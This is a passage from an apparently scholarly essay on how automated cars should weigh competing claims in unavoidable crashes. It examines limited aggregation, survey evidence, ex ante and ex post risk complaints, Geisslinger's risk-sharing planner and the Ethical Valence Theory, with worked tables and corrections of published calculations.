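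Liao and Lim accept such consequences. They would save one person from losing a limb rather than give a million people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries. They also discuss a one-inch cut that is just above the threshold and a 0.9-inch cut that is just below it. Preventing one of the longer cuts would then matter more than preventing many of the shorter ones. They reply that if the longer cut really is above the threshold, it must interfere with basic functioning in a way that the shorter one does not. They add that the threshold could be fuzzy, with some claims neither above nor below it.

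Their approach has a bigger problem in road crashes, because they classify a broken bone as a matter of basic health, which puts it above the threshold. If the twenty people at C face broken wrists, their claims can be added together against a death, and C beats A by 160 to 100. Thirteen broken wrists would be enough to outweigh the death. Most of the injuries that crash software tries to predict are at least this serious, so a car using this threshold would behave much like one that added up every claim.

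They also prefer to say that claims below the threshold never oblige anyone to act, so a rescuer may spare five people liver spots instead of sparing ten others. If rescuers had to help the ten, then adding one dying person to each group would mean either that liver spots decide who lives or that adding equal claims to both sides changes the result. This position is coherent, but designers still have to program some choice, and they have no obvious reason to make a machine indifferent between five small harms and ten.

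### What surveys have found

Defenders of limited aggregation often say that it fits common moral opinion. Voorhoeve's earlier survey supported this claim, but most participants were students or philosophers. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) sought the views of the wider British public. They collected 446 responses online and analysed 389. Most of those excluded had not ranked the illnesses in the expected order of severity.

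Participants advised a health director who could fund only one of two programmes. One would cure a fatal immune disorder, and the other would cure either paraplegia or a nail disease that caused slight discomfort. They first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. Those who chose to cure the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding, or said that no number would be enough.

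About 71 per cent said that no number of nail cures would outweigh the fatal disorder, but only 13 per cent said so about paraplegia. A third of participants fitted limited aggregation, because they put the fatal disorder first when the groups were equal in size and let some number of cases of paraplegia, but no number of nail cures, outweigh it. Another 12 per cent aggregated in both cases, and 12 per cent in neither. The remaining 44 per cent gave answers that none of these theories allows, usually by giving equal priority to 100 deaths and 100 cases of paraplegia. The share fitting limited aggregation falls to 25 per cent if we exclude people who gave death and paraplegia equal priority but thought them nearly equally bad.

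These results count against full aggregation more clearly than they support ARC. More people chose in line with limited aggregation than with either of the other two theories, but they were still a minority. An earlier American survey of 827 people, which Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, found a similar contrast. Forty per cent would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, but only 7 per cent always favoured the ten when the alternative was curing people of paraplegia.

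Kneer and Viehoff reported more support for limited aggregation in the United States, at 58 per cent, but their measure was looser. They recruited 127 people and analysed 77 after attention and comprehension checks. Participants compared every pair of four conditions: fatal appendicitis, a benign growth in the lining of the brain that caused constant and often severe headaches, a damaged knee and a small cyst on the hand. For each pair, they said how many people with the milder condition a hospital would have to treat to outweigh ten people with the worse one, or that no number would be enough. The 58 per cent answered "no number" for at least one pair but not for all six, so the group includes people who refused to aggregate in five of the six pairs. Another 39 per cent always refused, and only 3 per cent always gave a number. Even when the milder condition was the brain growth, 68 per cent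 said that no number of patients could outweigh ten deaths from appendicitis.

A designer could not take a cut-off from any of these surveys. Luptakova and Voorhoeve say that their study design cannot show where people draw the line, or whether they use a fixed threshold or compare claims. The surveys also asked whom to help, whereas a car may have to decide whom to hit. Tomlin points out that someone can think we should save the larger group without thinking that we may kill one person to do it.

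## Weighing claims when outcomes are uncertain

The crew of the rescue boat knew who would die and who would break a wrist. A car's software can never predict injuries with that certainty, because the tyres may grip better or worse than predicted and a pedestrian who has started across the road may run on or step back. Steering one way rather than another changes each person's chance of injury, so software that compares people's claims has to take these chances into account.

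The usual tool is expected harm, which is the sum of the harms to one person in each possible outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Keeling describes a case where it is uncertain whether a pedestrian will step out in front of a car. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she will, and she would lose 80 points in the collision, her expected harm is 16 points. A designer who wants the smallest total loss would add this to everyone else's expected harm. A designer who compares claims keeps each person's figure separate, but has to decide whether 16 correctly measures the pedestrian's complaint, since she will lose either 80 points or nothing.

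Suppose a car can only swerve left or right. Swerving left gives a motorcyclist a 10 per cent risk of death. Swerving right gives each of twenty people at a tram stop a 1 per cent risk, and these risks are independent.

An ex ante complaint is an objection based on the risk a person faced before the outcome was known. The motorcyclist can object to a 10 per cent risk, and nobody at the tram stop can object to more than 1 per cent. If complaints cannot be added together, the car should swerve towards the tram stop, even if two thousand people are standing there.

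An ex post complaint is an objection based on the harm someone suffers once the outcome is known, discounted by the chance that anyone suffers it. The chance that at least one of the twenty people at the tram stop would die is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, though nobody can say in advance who it would be. That person's complaint against dying, discounted to 18 per cent, is stronger than the motorcyclist's at 10 per cent, so the car should swerve towards the motorcyclist. This holds only if there are at least eleven people at the stop, because the chance that at least one dies is 9.6 per cent with ten people and 10.5 per cent with eleven.

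Swerving towards the motorcyclist also leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.1 rather than 0.2. But comparing ex post complaints differs from minimising deaths, because its result depends on how the twenty risks are connected.

| If the car swerves towards the twenty | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Ex post answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one of them can die | 0.2 | 20% | Expose the motorcyclist |
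| Their risks are independent | 0.2 | 18% | Expose the motorcyclist |
| They all die or all survive | 0.2 | 1% | Expose the twenty |

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, makes this point with cases in which each of forty million Californians faces a one-in-forty-million risk of death. If the risks are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies. If a gas will kill either everyone or no one, the chance that anyone dies is only one in forty million. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, yet the strongest ex post complaint is grave in the first and trivial in the second. Defenders of ex post complaints must therefore give up the attractive idea that equal expected losses are equally hard to justify. Software that weighed such complaints would also need to estimate how people's risks are correlated, since the passengers of a bus,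 for example, may all die in the same crash.

### Frick's defence of ex ante complaints

Scanlon originally used ex post complaints but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of an article by the philosopher Johann Frick. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. Three vaccines are available:

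- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the others.
- The third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 whom the doctors can already identify.

With the second vaccine, at least one child is virtually certain to die. A death is a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg, so someone who compares ex post complaints must choose the first vaccine and leave a million children on crutches. Frick thinks this is wrong. He asks what we would choose for one child, Ann, if we cared only about her. Rüger scores full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine then gives Ann 8, and the second gives her an expected 9.99. The same calculation holds for every child, so the doctors can tell each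 one, including those who will die, that they chose what was best for that child on the evidence they had. The doctors could not say this to the thousand identified children if they chose the third vaccine.

Frick's argument supports the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option that gives everyone higher expected well-being than any alternative. The principle does not settle the tram-stop case, because each manoeuvre gives somebody lower expected well-being than an alternative would.

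Frick offers another argument about conflicts of that kind. A trapped miner, Jones, will die unless he is rescued. The money for his rescue could instead reduce each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, saving two lives on average. If only one other miner would benefit, we should clearly rescue Jones. Each of the hundred has the same claim as that one miner, so none of them has a stronger claim than Jones. Frick concludes that anyone who favours the hundred because some of them will probably die is adding up complaints across different possible outcomes.

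Rüger replies that this kind of adding is less objectionable than adding up headaches, because nobody suffers the total pain of a thousand people's headaches, but when a hundred people each face a small risk of death, one of them may die. He also denies that ex post complaints require abandoning Jones, because the chance that two or more of the others will die is only about 60 per cent. On the definition used here, Jones has the strongest complaint in any case, because his death is certain, while the chance that at least one of the hundred dies is about 87 per cent.

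With a thousand other miners, the expected loss rises to twenty lives, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too far if it still favours Jones. He would then count the overall loss of well-being as a separate consideration. Rüger objects that a defender of ex post complaints could make the same exception to justify the second vaccine. The tram-stop case needs a similar exception, because with two thousand people at the stop, the ex ante answer means accepting twenty expected deaths to avoid a tenth of one. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, traces this tension between helping those most at risk and saving the greater number to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all.

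The dispute also arises under limited aggregation. Kauppinen suggests that, other things being equal, a car should minimise the sum of relevant expected harms. Suppose again that death scores 100 and the cut-off is a quarter. If designers discount for risk first, each person at the tram stop has a claim of 1 against the motorcyclist's 10, so none of the twenty counts. If they test relevance first, they compare one death with another, so all twenty count and outweigh the motorcyclist by 20 to 10. Steuwer argues for discounting first because otherwise, when a rescuer can save only one of two dying people, a tiny risk of death to a third person could settle the choice.

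### Victims nobody can identify

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example of a field with an unexploded mine. A hundred labourers are about to till the field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. You could clear it safely, but going out in bad weather would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the labourer's injury. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of being the victim, so each one's ex ante complaint is a tenth as strong as yours, and judged by these complaints, you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau objects that somebody will certainly be hurt, and that not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount the injury.

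Rüger makes the same objection with a case in which a villain holds twenty-six hostages in separate boxes. He will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other twenty-five, which are made of thicker glass. In the second case, flying glass will permanently disfigure the people in those boxes, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should save her, whichever kind of complaint you use. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so it is in every hostage's ex ante interest to let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. But that person stands to lose just as much as if you could see who it was.

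*Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026) raises a similar problem involving a vaccine. Without the vaccine, every inhabitant of a place will lose a finger. The vaccine prevents this but kills anyone with a certain gene, which exactly ten inhabitants have. Vaccinating seems wrong to many people even when nobody knows who the ten are. The ex ante view itself implies that vaccinating would be wrong if they were identified.

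Frick replies that there are reasonable limits to how much we must do to find out who will be harmed, and that within those limits we can justify a decision to each person by the chances it gave her. This reply is sensible when a car has half a second to act, but less convincing when its manufacturer could have installed a better sensor.

Steuwer defends a different version of the ex ante view, in which the strength of a complaint depends on whether the victim is already determined, even if nobody can identify her. Suppose a car must either hit a bus or expose a motorcyclist to a 10 per cent risk of death. The bus signals that one of its twenty passengers is not wearing a seat belt, but not which one. A collision would certainly kill that passenger and leave the others unhurt. On Frick's version, each passenger faces a 5 per cent risk, so the car should hit the bus. On Steuwer's, the passenger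 without a belt has a complaint against certain death, so the car should endanger the motorcyclist. Steuwer's answer seems better. But if pure chance would determine which passenger died, Steuwer would discount each passenger's complaint to reflect a 5 per cent risk and agree with Frick.

Software could rarely distinguish a 5 per cent probability that reflects real chance from one that reflects ignorance about something already settled, such as whether a shape behind a parked van is a child.

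### The single manoeuvre or the programmed policy

Scanlon's original objection to the ex ante view concerned rules that are in everyone's interest when people adopt them but later greatly harm some people. Suikkanen's example is a rule that forces a tiny, randomly chosen minority to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research brought large enough benefits, the rule would improve everyone's prospects before anyone was chosen, yet it would clearly wrong the people chosen.

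Frick splits the policy into stages and requires each stage to be justifiable given what people know at that point. The medical rule fails this test because, once the lottery has picked someone, she faces a grave risk and can object to it. A crash rule also has stages, since programmers write it before the car carries it out. Judging those stages separately can change the answer to the tram-stop case.

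Suppose automated cars face this choice a thousand times, each time with different people, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the twenty-one positions.

| Rule | Each person's risk of death per emergency, before positions are known | Expected deaths in 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Expose the one | 0.48% | 100 |
| Expose the twenty | 0.95% | 200 |

A policy of exposing the one person halves everyone's risk, so it is in everyone's interest. But at the moment of the swerve, that person, the motorcyclist, has the strongest ex ante complaint. If every stage has to pass Frick's test, designers must therefore reject the policy.

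Ex post complaints also give little help in choosing a policy. Over a thousand emergencies, somebody is almost certain to die under both rules, so the strongest complaints are virtually equal and the rules differ only in the number of deaths. Taken strictly, ex post complaints might even rule out road traffic, because somebody's death is a much stronger complaint than anyone's inconvenience. Suikkanen notes that critics have made this objection about aviation and bridge building, and that Scanlon answered it by appealing to a reasonable level of precaution. Suikkanen proposes letting people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they live with.

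It seems right to direct complaints mainly at the policy, because that is what programmers choose. But designers should not judge a policy only by the average risk it gives each person. A rule that sends cars onto the pavement whenever this saves more lives might lower everyone's average risk and still give a pedestrian on the pavement a serious objection. A reasonable compromise is to choose rules by the risks they create over time, but reject any rule that would impose a grave and nearly certain harm on one person to spare others much smaller harms. Under this compromise, the motorcyclist's 10 per cent risk would not be enough to reject the first rule in the table.

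### People who walk but never ride

The table is based on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in any position. Someone who never rides in a car cannot benefit from a rule that protects passengers, and the rule may put her at greater risk as a pedestrian. The following invented figures show annual deaths per million people from crashes in which harm was unavoidable.

| Type of person | Cars favour passengers | Cars favour pedestrians |
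|---|---|---|
| Rides and walks | 5 (1 riding, 4 walking) | 7 (6 riding, 1 walking) |
| Only walks | 4 | 1 |

People who both ride and walk are safer by 2 per million if cars favour passengers, while people who only walk are safer by 3 per million if cars favour pedestrians. Those who only walk have the stronger ex ante complaint, so comparing complaints pairwise supports favouring pedestrians, even if only one person in a thousand never rides. An average for the whole population would then support favouring passengers and hide the walkers' objection. Asking people to choose without knowing their own position could also hide it, if they assumed they were equally likely to be anyone.

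People who only walk might still welcome automated cars in general if these cars brake more reliably than human drivers. They object to how the rule divides the remaining risk. They also have little influence on manufacturers, since they are not customers. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms, which usually respond to what consumers want, would follow an ethical restriction that reduced their profits.

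Compensating victims might make such a rule easier to justify, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated. If an injured pedestrian can complain only about having faced a one-in-a-million risk, the theory gives no obvious reason to treat her differently from everyone else who faced that risk and was unhurt. Her compensation is easier to explain in terms of ex post complaints, because they take account of her injury.

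### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues have turned several of these ideas into open-source software. Their planner works in all traffic, not only in emergencies, and repeats the same steps throughout the journey:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each one would create for every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
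3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level available.
4. It follows the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, then plans again.

The planner calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause, and estimates that harm from the injury curves described earlier. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will probably go and how far they might stray from that path. This probability leaves out other uncertainties, such as undetected objects or imprecise steering. Because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, the planner uses only each person's highest risk along a trajectory. If someone's risk is 0.01, then 0.03, then 0.02, the planner records 0.03.

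These individual figures correspond to ex ante complaints. The planner uses the formula that produced the 18 per cent figure only to combine the automated car's own risks from several possible collisions when checking the risk limit. It never calculates the chance that at least one person in a group will be hurt.

The cost of a trajectory's risk combines four terms:

risk cost = w_B × total + w_E × equality + w_M × worst case − w_B × responsibility

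The *w*s are weights that designers choose. The total term is the average risk across all road users, and the equality term is the average difference in risk between each pair of them. The worst-case term is based on maximin but considers only the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. The planner reduces this term's influence by raising that harm, which is between 0 and 1, to a power of at least 1. The responsibility term subtracts part of the risk to people who helped create the danger.

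Applying the formula to the tram-stop case shows what the equality term does. We assume equal weights, no responsibility and a harm of 1 for death, and leave out the automated car's own risk.

| Manoeuvre | Total term | Equality term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the motorcyclist | 0.0048 | 0.0095 | 0.0143 |
| Expose the twenty | 0.0095 | 0.0010 | 0.0105 |

The worst-case term is the same for both manoeuvres, so the planner exposes the twenty people at the stop. The total term alone would expose the motorcyclist. The number of people still matters, because with twenty-nine or more at the stop, the full formula would expose the motorcyclist instead. Minimising expected deaths would expose the motorcyclist with eleven or more people at the stop.

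However, the equality term can also count against reducing someone's risk. Suppose two people each face a 5 per cent risk, and another trajectory would lower one person's risk to 3 per cent without affecting the other. The average falls from 0.05 to 0.04, but the difference rises from 0 to 0.02, so the sum increases from 0.05 to 0.06. If the trajectories are otherwise equal, the planner leaves both at 5 per cent. This choice benefits nobody, so no one could justify it to the person who could have been safer. A small enough weight on equality would avoid the result in this example.

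Equal weights do not give the terms equal influence either. The two sums in the table differ by less than 0.004, but the worst-case terms would differ by 0.1 if the greatest possible harm were 0.9 for one manoeuvre and 1 for the other, and the power were 1. The worst-case term would then determine which manoeuvre is chosen.

The responsibility term covers more than breaking traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a small share because their vehicles' mass creates danger, which gives some extra protection to people on foot. A driver who could hit the car in front also bears responsibility because of the options open to them. The published formula adds up the discounts for responsibility, whereas the total term averages the risks. With twenty road users, a person with a risk of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the average. If she is half responsible, the formula subtracts 0.05, which could reward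 the planner for endangering her. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the opposite, and dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would fix this.

The maximum acceptable risk limits what the car may do for convenience. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit, the car stays behind. The car may exceed the limit only when it has no better option, and the planner then ignores comfort and travel time. But the limit applies to one manoeuvre at a time. If it were one in a million, a pedestrian who met 5,000 cars a year, each just within the limit, would face an annual risk of about 0.5 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to consider how often people encounter these cars before setting the limit.

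The 2,000 simulated scenarios covered cities, the countryside and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues compared the planner, which was designed to share risk fairly, with the selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard version that did not account for risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they examined the 100 highest for each group of road users. The planner and the selfish version both reduced risk for every group compared with the standard version, and the planner improved on the selfish version most clearly for pedestrians and cyclists.

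The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the fair and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The evidence that the fair planner protects these groups better therefore comes mainly from its own predictions. The researchers tested only one set of parameters, with equal weights, and did not propose final weights or a risk limit. They want society to agree on these, perhaps with differences between countries or individuals. Letting individuals choose would be hard to justify to pedestrians, whose safety would then depend on the settings in someone else's car.

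The more recent planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues can switch between the perspectives of all road users, which resembles the first step of Nagel's pairwise comparison. Nagel would then look for the strongest complaint, whereas the planner minimizes risk from whichever perspective, or balance of perspectives, its designers select.

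## A complete procedure for vehicles: the Ethical Valence Theory

The Ethical Valence Theory combines most of these choices in one procedure. Evans and colleagues designed it for cases where the software finds no action that is both safe and lawful. Each road user has a claim based on the threatened injury and a valence, a rank that reflects what the public finds acceptable. A rule called the moral profile then selects the action by settling conflicts between passengers' claims and those of other road users. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems* (2021), Evans describes the aim as balancing the constraints of morality and public acceptability.

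The software works through these steps:

1. It takes in the car's position, direction, speed and steering angle, and the position and velocity of everyone nearby.
2. It predicts the crash that each available action would cause and calculates the harm to every road user, counting each vehicle as one road user.
3. It works out each road user's expected harm under each action, allowing for the chance that the car ends up in a different crash from the one planned.
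4. It finds the road user with the highest valence.
5. It checks which crashes would be severe, using the speed thresholds given earlier.
6. It applies the moral profile that its designers chose.

Evans and colleagues illustrate valences with a ranking by age and type of road user. They based it on studies suggesting that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. (Whether software may consider age at all is a separate question.)

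| Rank | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian aged 18 or under |
| B | Pedestrian aged 65 or over |
| C | Vehicle passenger aged 18 or under |
| D | Vehicle passenger aged 65 or over |
| E | Adult pedestrian |
| F | Adult vehicle passenger |

A vehicle's rank depends on how many highly ranked people it carries. In the street case, the young pedestrian comes first. The oncoming car comes second because it carries a young person and an old one, and the automated car comes last because it carries a young person and two adults.

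Evans and colleagues give two examples of moral profiles. Under risk-averse altruism, the car minimises expected harm to the highest-ranked road user as long as its own passengers do not face a severe risk, on the view that passengers may accept some injury for others but not death or serious disability. Under threshold egoism, the car minimises expected harm to its passengers as long as nobody with a higher valence faces a severe risk. If a profile's condition cannot be met, the car protects the other side instead.

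### The street case at two speeds

In the first version of the street case, both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second. The automated car would hit the oncoming car at a closing speed of 23.1 metres per second, the pedestrian at 14.1 and the wall at 14.2. All three speeds are far above the thresholds for a severe crash. The published harms are as follows.

| Action | Harm to passengers if the crash happens | Harm to the road user struck | Passengers' expected harm | Oncoming car's expected harm | Pedestrian's expected harm |
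|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the oncoming car | 8.77 | 16.80 | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Straight on, into the pedestrian | 0 | 15.71 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Right, into the wall | 15.80 | 0 | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

Under the altruist profile, the car hits the pedestrian. Since every crash counts as severe, the car stops protecting the pedestrian and minimises its passengers' expected harm, which is lowest, at 2.46, if it goes straight on. Under the egoist profile, the car hits the wall. This profile's condition also fails, so the car minimises expected harm to the people who outrank its passengers. Hitting the wall gives an expected harm of 0 for the oncoming car and 1.57 for the pedestrian, and no other action gives a lower figure for either.

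In the second version, both cars travel at 7.5 metres per second, and the oncoming car starts three metres closer. The closing speeds are 14.87 metres per second for the oncoming car, 5.63 for the pedestrian and 6.07 for the wall, so only the crash with the oncoming car is severe.

| Action | Harm to passengers if the crash happens | Harm to the road user struck | Passengers' expected harm | Oncoming car's expected harm | Pedestrian's expected harm |
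|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the oncoming car | 5.10 | 10.85 | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| Straight on, into the pedestrian | 0 | 5.63 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| Right, into the wall | 6.07 | 0 | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

Both choices now reverse. Under the altruist profile, the vehicle can protect the pedestrian without severe risk to its passengers, so it hits the wall and leaves her with 0.56 instead of 4.51. Under the egoist profile, it can protect the passengers without severe risk to the pedestrian, so it hits her and leaves them with 1.12 instead of 4.86.

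The profiles therefore behave as their names suggest only in the milder crash. When the stakes are highest, the altruist car runs down a child to protect its passengers, and the egoist car drives its passengers into a wall. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that switching completely from protecting one side to protecting the other may seem extreme, and say that countless compromises are possible.

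The switch happens at a precise speed. If the car would hit the pedestrian and the wall equally fast, and the crash with the oncoming car remains severe, the thresholds of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal crash produce these choices.

| Speed at impact (m/s) | Altruist profile | Egoist profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.94 | Wall | Pedestrian |
| Between 6.94 and 7.78 | Wall | Wall |
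| Above 7.78 | Pedestrian | Wall |

The altruist car spares the pedestrian at 7.7 metres per second but hits her at 7.8. That difference, about a third of a kilometre an hour, barely changes how badly anyone would be hurt, so it would be hard to explain to her family why it decided whether she was hit.

### Errors in the published calculation

The expected harms do not consistently follow the stated probabilities. Evans and colleagues give an action a 0.8 chance of going as planned and a 0.1 chance of producing each neighbouring result. The two swerves are at the ends of the range, so each has only one neighbour and a 0.9 chance of going as planned. The oncoming car's figure follows this rule (16.80 × 0.9 = 15.12), but the passengers' figures use 0.8 for both the same swerve (8.77 × 0.8 = 7.02) and the wall (15.80 × 0.8 = 12.64). The probabilities behind each of the passengers' figures therefore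 add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

With a value of 0.9 throughout, the passengers' expected harm at the higher speed rises from 7.02 to 7.89 for the oncoming car and from 12.64 to 14.22 for the wall. At the lower speed, the figures become 4.59 and 5.46. The choice stays the same under both profiles at either speed, because hitting the pedestrian was already best for the passengers.

A more important mismatch between the text and the printed algorithm is in how they test severity. The worked example uses the closing speed, but the algorithm that Evans and colleagues print for the altruist profile uses the change in the automated car's own velocity, which is much smaller when the car hits something lighter. At the lower speed, this change is 5.1 metres per second for the oncoming car, zero for the pedestrian and 6.07 for the wall. All three are below the thresholds, so the algorithm permits every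 action.

The two swerves then tie as the best action for the pedestrian, because each leaves her with an expected harm of 0.56. The algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the passengers, whose expected harm is 4.08 if they hit the oncoming car and 4.86 if they hit the wall. If the algorithm is followed as printed, the altruist profile therefore swerves into the oncoming car, where the expected harm of 9.76 is the highest in the table. The people in that car outrank the automated car's passengers, but the algorithm takes into account only the passengers and the highest-ranked road user.

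At the higher speed, the printed test gives the published answer for a different reason. Hitting the pedestrian does not slow the car in this model, so it is the only action that counts as safe for the passengers. Hitting the oncoming car fails the test because it would change the automated car's velocity by about 7.9 metres per second, and the limit is 7.78. If the change had been slightly smaller, this action would have passed, and the altruist car would have hit the oncoming car to spare the pedestrian.

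The printed test has a better rationale than a test based on closing speed, because the altruist profile's condition concerns the passengers' risk, and passengers are in little danger when their car hits a pedestrian. But the procedure needs another test for the risk to everyone else. Otherwise the software can direct a severe crash at people whose risk it has not assessed.

### The decision rules of 2023

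In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues changed valences from ranks into numerical weights that multiply each person's expected harm. The 2020 version used valences only in dilemmas, but the chapter also applied them to ordinary driving, where the car would slow down or leave more room near people whose claims outweigh its passengers'.

The chapter offers three rules for choosing between crashes when one is unavoidable. The Rawlsian rule minimises the largest expected harm, provided the others' harms stay below a danger threshold. The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of expected harms. The egalitarian rule minimises a sum in which each harm is multiplied by a variance, so that unequal harms count for more. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) had proposed earlier versions of these rules without valences.

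The chapter has no worked example, so the table below applies the first two rules to the figures from the street case, at 15 metres per second and with every weight set to 1. The bottom row counts each occupant separately, assuming that everyone in a vehicle faces the same harm.

| Quantity to minimise | Oncoming car | Pedestrian | Wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected harm | 15.12 | 12.57 | 12.64 | Pedestrian |
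| Sum, one figure per vehicle or pedestrian | 23.71 | 16.71 | 14.21 | Wall |
| Sum, one figure per person | 52.87 | 23.31 | 39.49 | Pedestrian |

The danger threshold affects the choice between the pedestrian and the wall only if it is set below 2.46, the passengers' expected harm if the car goes straight on. Correcting the probabilities raises the wall's largest harm to 14.22 and its total harm to 15.79 but changes none of the choices. The choices also stay the same at 7.5 metres per second. Unlike the moral profiles, these rules still favour the same party when a crash becomes severe.

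The largest-harm rule comes very close to selecting the wall. With the published figures, it would do so if the pedestrian's harm were 0.6 per cent higher. With the corrected figures, her harm would have to be 13 per cent higher, as it would be if her chance of severe injury were about 20 per cent instead of the assumed 10 per cent. The British crash records described earlier suggest a much higher chance at this speed, so a realistic figure would probably make the rule select the wall, although the calculation may also underestimate the passengers' chance of severe injury.

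The two sums disagree because the formula gives a car with three people the same weight as one person on foot. De Moura and colleagues say that their method ignores the number of people in a vehicle. This makes sense for the largest-harm rule, where extra people with the same injury make no difference, but not for a rule based on utilitarianism, which is supposed to count everyone's suffering. A designer who wants the smallest total harm should use the sum per person. With the two people in the oncoming car counted separately, that sum favors hitting the pedestrian once the automated car carries two people.

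Small weights can have the same effect. Under the sum with one figure per vehicle, multiplying the passengers' harm by 1.25 is enough to switch the choice from the wall to the pedestrian. With the corrected probabilities, 1.08 is enough. Evans and colleagues suggest agreeing on the right result in a set of standard cases and then finding weights that produce it. If the standard cases rest on inaccurate injury figures, the weights will compensate for the errors without revealing them, and may give bad results in other cases.

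Under the Rawlsian rule, the car must also obey the traffic code even in a dilemma, and it must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. The chapter gives a strict ban on using the pavement as an example of the second restriction. Requiring the car to obey the traffic code reverses the priority in the 2020 article, which put avoiding harm to people first. In the street case, this requirement would rule out crossing a solid line into the oncoming car's lane. If the car also had to cross the pavement to reach the wall, hitting the pedestrian would be the only option left, and the software would have no harms to compare.

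### Does the variance measure inequality?

A rule meant to prevent very unequal outcomes should measure how much harm differs between people under each action. The 2023 chapter instead describes the variance as a measure of disparity "between actions". On that reading, the software compares a person's harm under one action with that same person's average harm across all the actions, and never compares one person's harm with another's.

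Suppose two people would each suffer a harm of 5 under one action, while under another the first would suffer 9 and the second 1. The first person's average across the two actions is 7 and the second's is 3, so each person's harm differs from their own average by 2 under both actions. The rule squares each gap, multiplies it by that person's harm under the action, and adds the results. Both actions score 40, even though one outcome is perfectly equal and the other very unequal.

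The original simulation seems to have used a more sensible measure, which compares each road user's harm with the average for all road users under the same action. The totals that de Moura and colleagues report match this calculation. In the two-person example, it gives 0 for the equal outcome and 160 for the unequal one.

The two readings lead to different choices in the street case at 15 metres per second. Comparing road users gives scores of 856 for the oncoming car, 665 for the pedestrian and 805 for the wall, so the car hits the pedestrian. Comparing actions gives 1,392, 761 and 372, so the car hits the wall. A programmer who followed the chapter's description could therefore build a car that chooses differently from one using the original calculation.

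Even the comparison between road users does not protect people reliably. If everybody suffers the same harm, the score is zero, however severe the harm. De Moura and colleagues' own simulation shows a consequence this can have. Their car faced two pedestrians and an oncoming vehicle, and two of its possible actions steered the same way at different speeds.

| Action | Automated car | First pedestrian | Oncoming vehicle | Second pedestrian | Score |
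|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Speed up | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

The egalitarian rule chose to speed up, although this increased everyone's expected harm and put a second pedestrian in danger. The score fell because the second pedestrian's harm brought the average closer to the first pedestrian's. De Moura and colleagues accept that the rule did worse than the other two here and suggest trying a measure other than variance. No one could justify this choice to either pedestrian, since holding the same speed would have been better for everyone. Geisslinger and colleagues' equality term has a similar flaw, but designers can limit its effect by giving it a small weight. The egalitarian rule multiplies every harm by a variance, so it has no separate term to limit.

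### How far the theory follows competing claims

The 2020 article starts from individual claims and adopts Scanlon's restrictions to prevent aggregation. The two moral profiles never add one road user's harm to another's, but the number of people still affects the valences. A car carrying two children outranks a car carrying one, which is the kind of result the individualist restriction was meant to prevent.

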